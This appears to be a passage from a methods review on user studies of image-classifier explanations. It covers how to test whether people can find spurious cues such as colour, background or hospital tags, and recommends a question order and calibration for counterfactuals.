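| Question to the reader | What success shows | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this listed attribute relevant? | The reader can confirm a cue once somebody names it | The list supplies the name |
| What does the classifier use? | The reader can find and name the cue | Some people notice a pattern but can't describe it |
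| What will the classifier predict? | The reader has a rule that works on these images | Knowing the true class may be enough |
| Would you deploy it? | The reader found a problem and objects to it | Tolerance of the cue, or general suspicion |

Even the 82% who found colour with counterfactuals had help, because the questionnaire asked about colour by name. Other studies gave participants stronger hints. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants first read about a wolf classifier that relies on snow. They then marked irrelevant concepts on lists, and the researchers had added possible spurious concepts to one of these lists. For *DEXTER* (2025), 100 online workers rated how clearly the written reports reflected the presence or absence of bias. Such tasks suit an investigator who wants to check a suspicion, but they don't test whether an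 explanation would have raised it.

Prediction tasks need a different safeguard. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants study images with explanations and the classifier's decisions, then predict its decisions on new images without explanations. If the classifier is usually right, participants who recognise the object will do well without learning anything about the classifier. A study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) therefore used images on which the classifier was wrong half the time, so that participants who always named the true class would score 50%. If a cue has been planted, the test images should also separate it from the class.

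Satisfaction and trust are even weaker evidence that people can find a cue. In *GANterfactual*, people understood a pneumonia classifier better with counterfactual X-rays than with two kinds of heatmap, and were more satisfied and more trusting. That added trust would be harmful if the classifier relied on a hospital tag. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, five ophthalmologists told healthy from diseased retinas about equally well in real images (81%) and counterfactual ones (78%). Experts can evidently recognize disease in such images, but nobody asked them to work out what the classifier relied on.

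### Presenting an explanation to a reader

The image grid is a sensible place to start, because it needs only the classifier's scores and did about as well as the counterfactuals in the one direct comparison. A team with a more elaborate display can compare it with the grid by showing each to a separate group, with the same number of images. Sixt and colleagues put the cost of such a comparison at about £1,400.

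Counterfactuals need calibration against an attribute that the classifier is known to ignore. The investigator can generate a few rows for a classifier trained on images in which background and class are unrelated, to show readers how much the background changes anyway. She can also print the measured changes beside each row. A few lines of code can measure brightness or average colour without a trained observer. Readers should also judge some irrelevant attributes, because otherwise a method that leads them to call everything relevant will appear to succeed.

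The order of the questions matters most when the cue is unknown. Readers should first describe in their own words what the classifier seems to use, then see a list of candidate cues, and finally say whether the cue is acceptable. This order lets investigators test separately whether readers can find the cue, recognise it and object to it. Readers who see the list first can no longer give a description uninfluenced by it. The same applies to an investigator who wrote the list, so a colleague who hasn't seen it should examine the explanations first.
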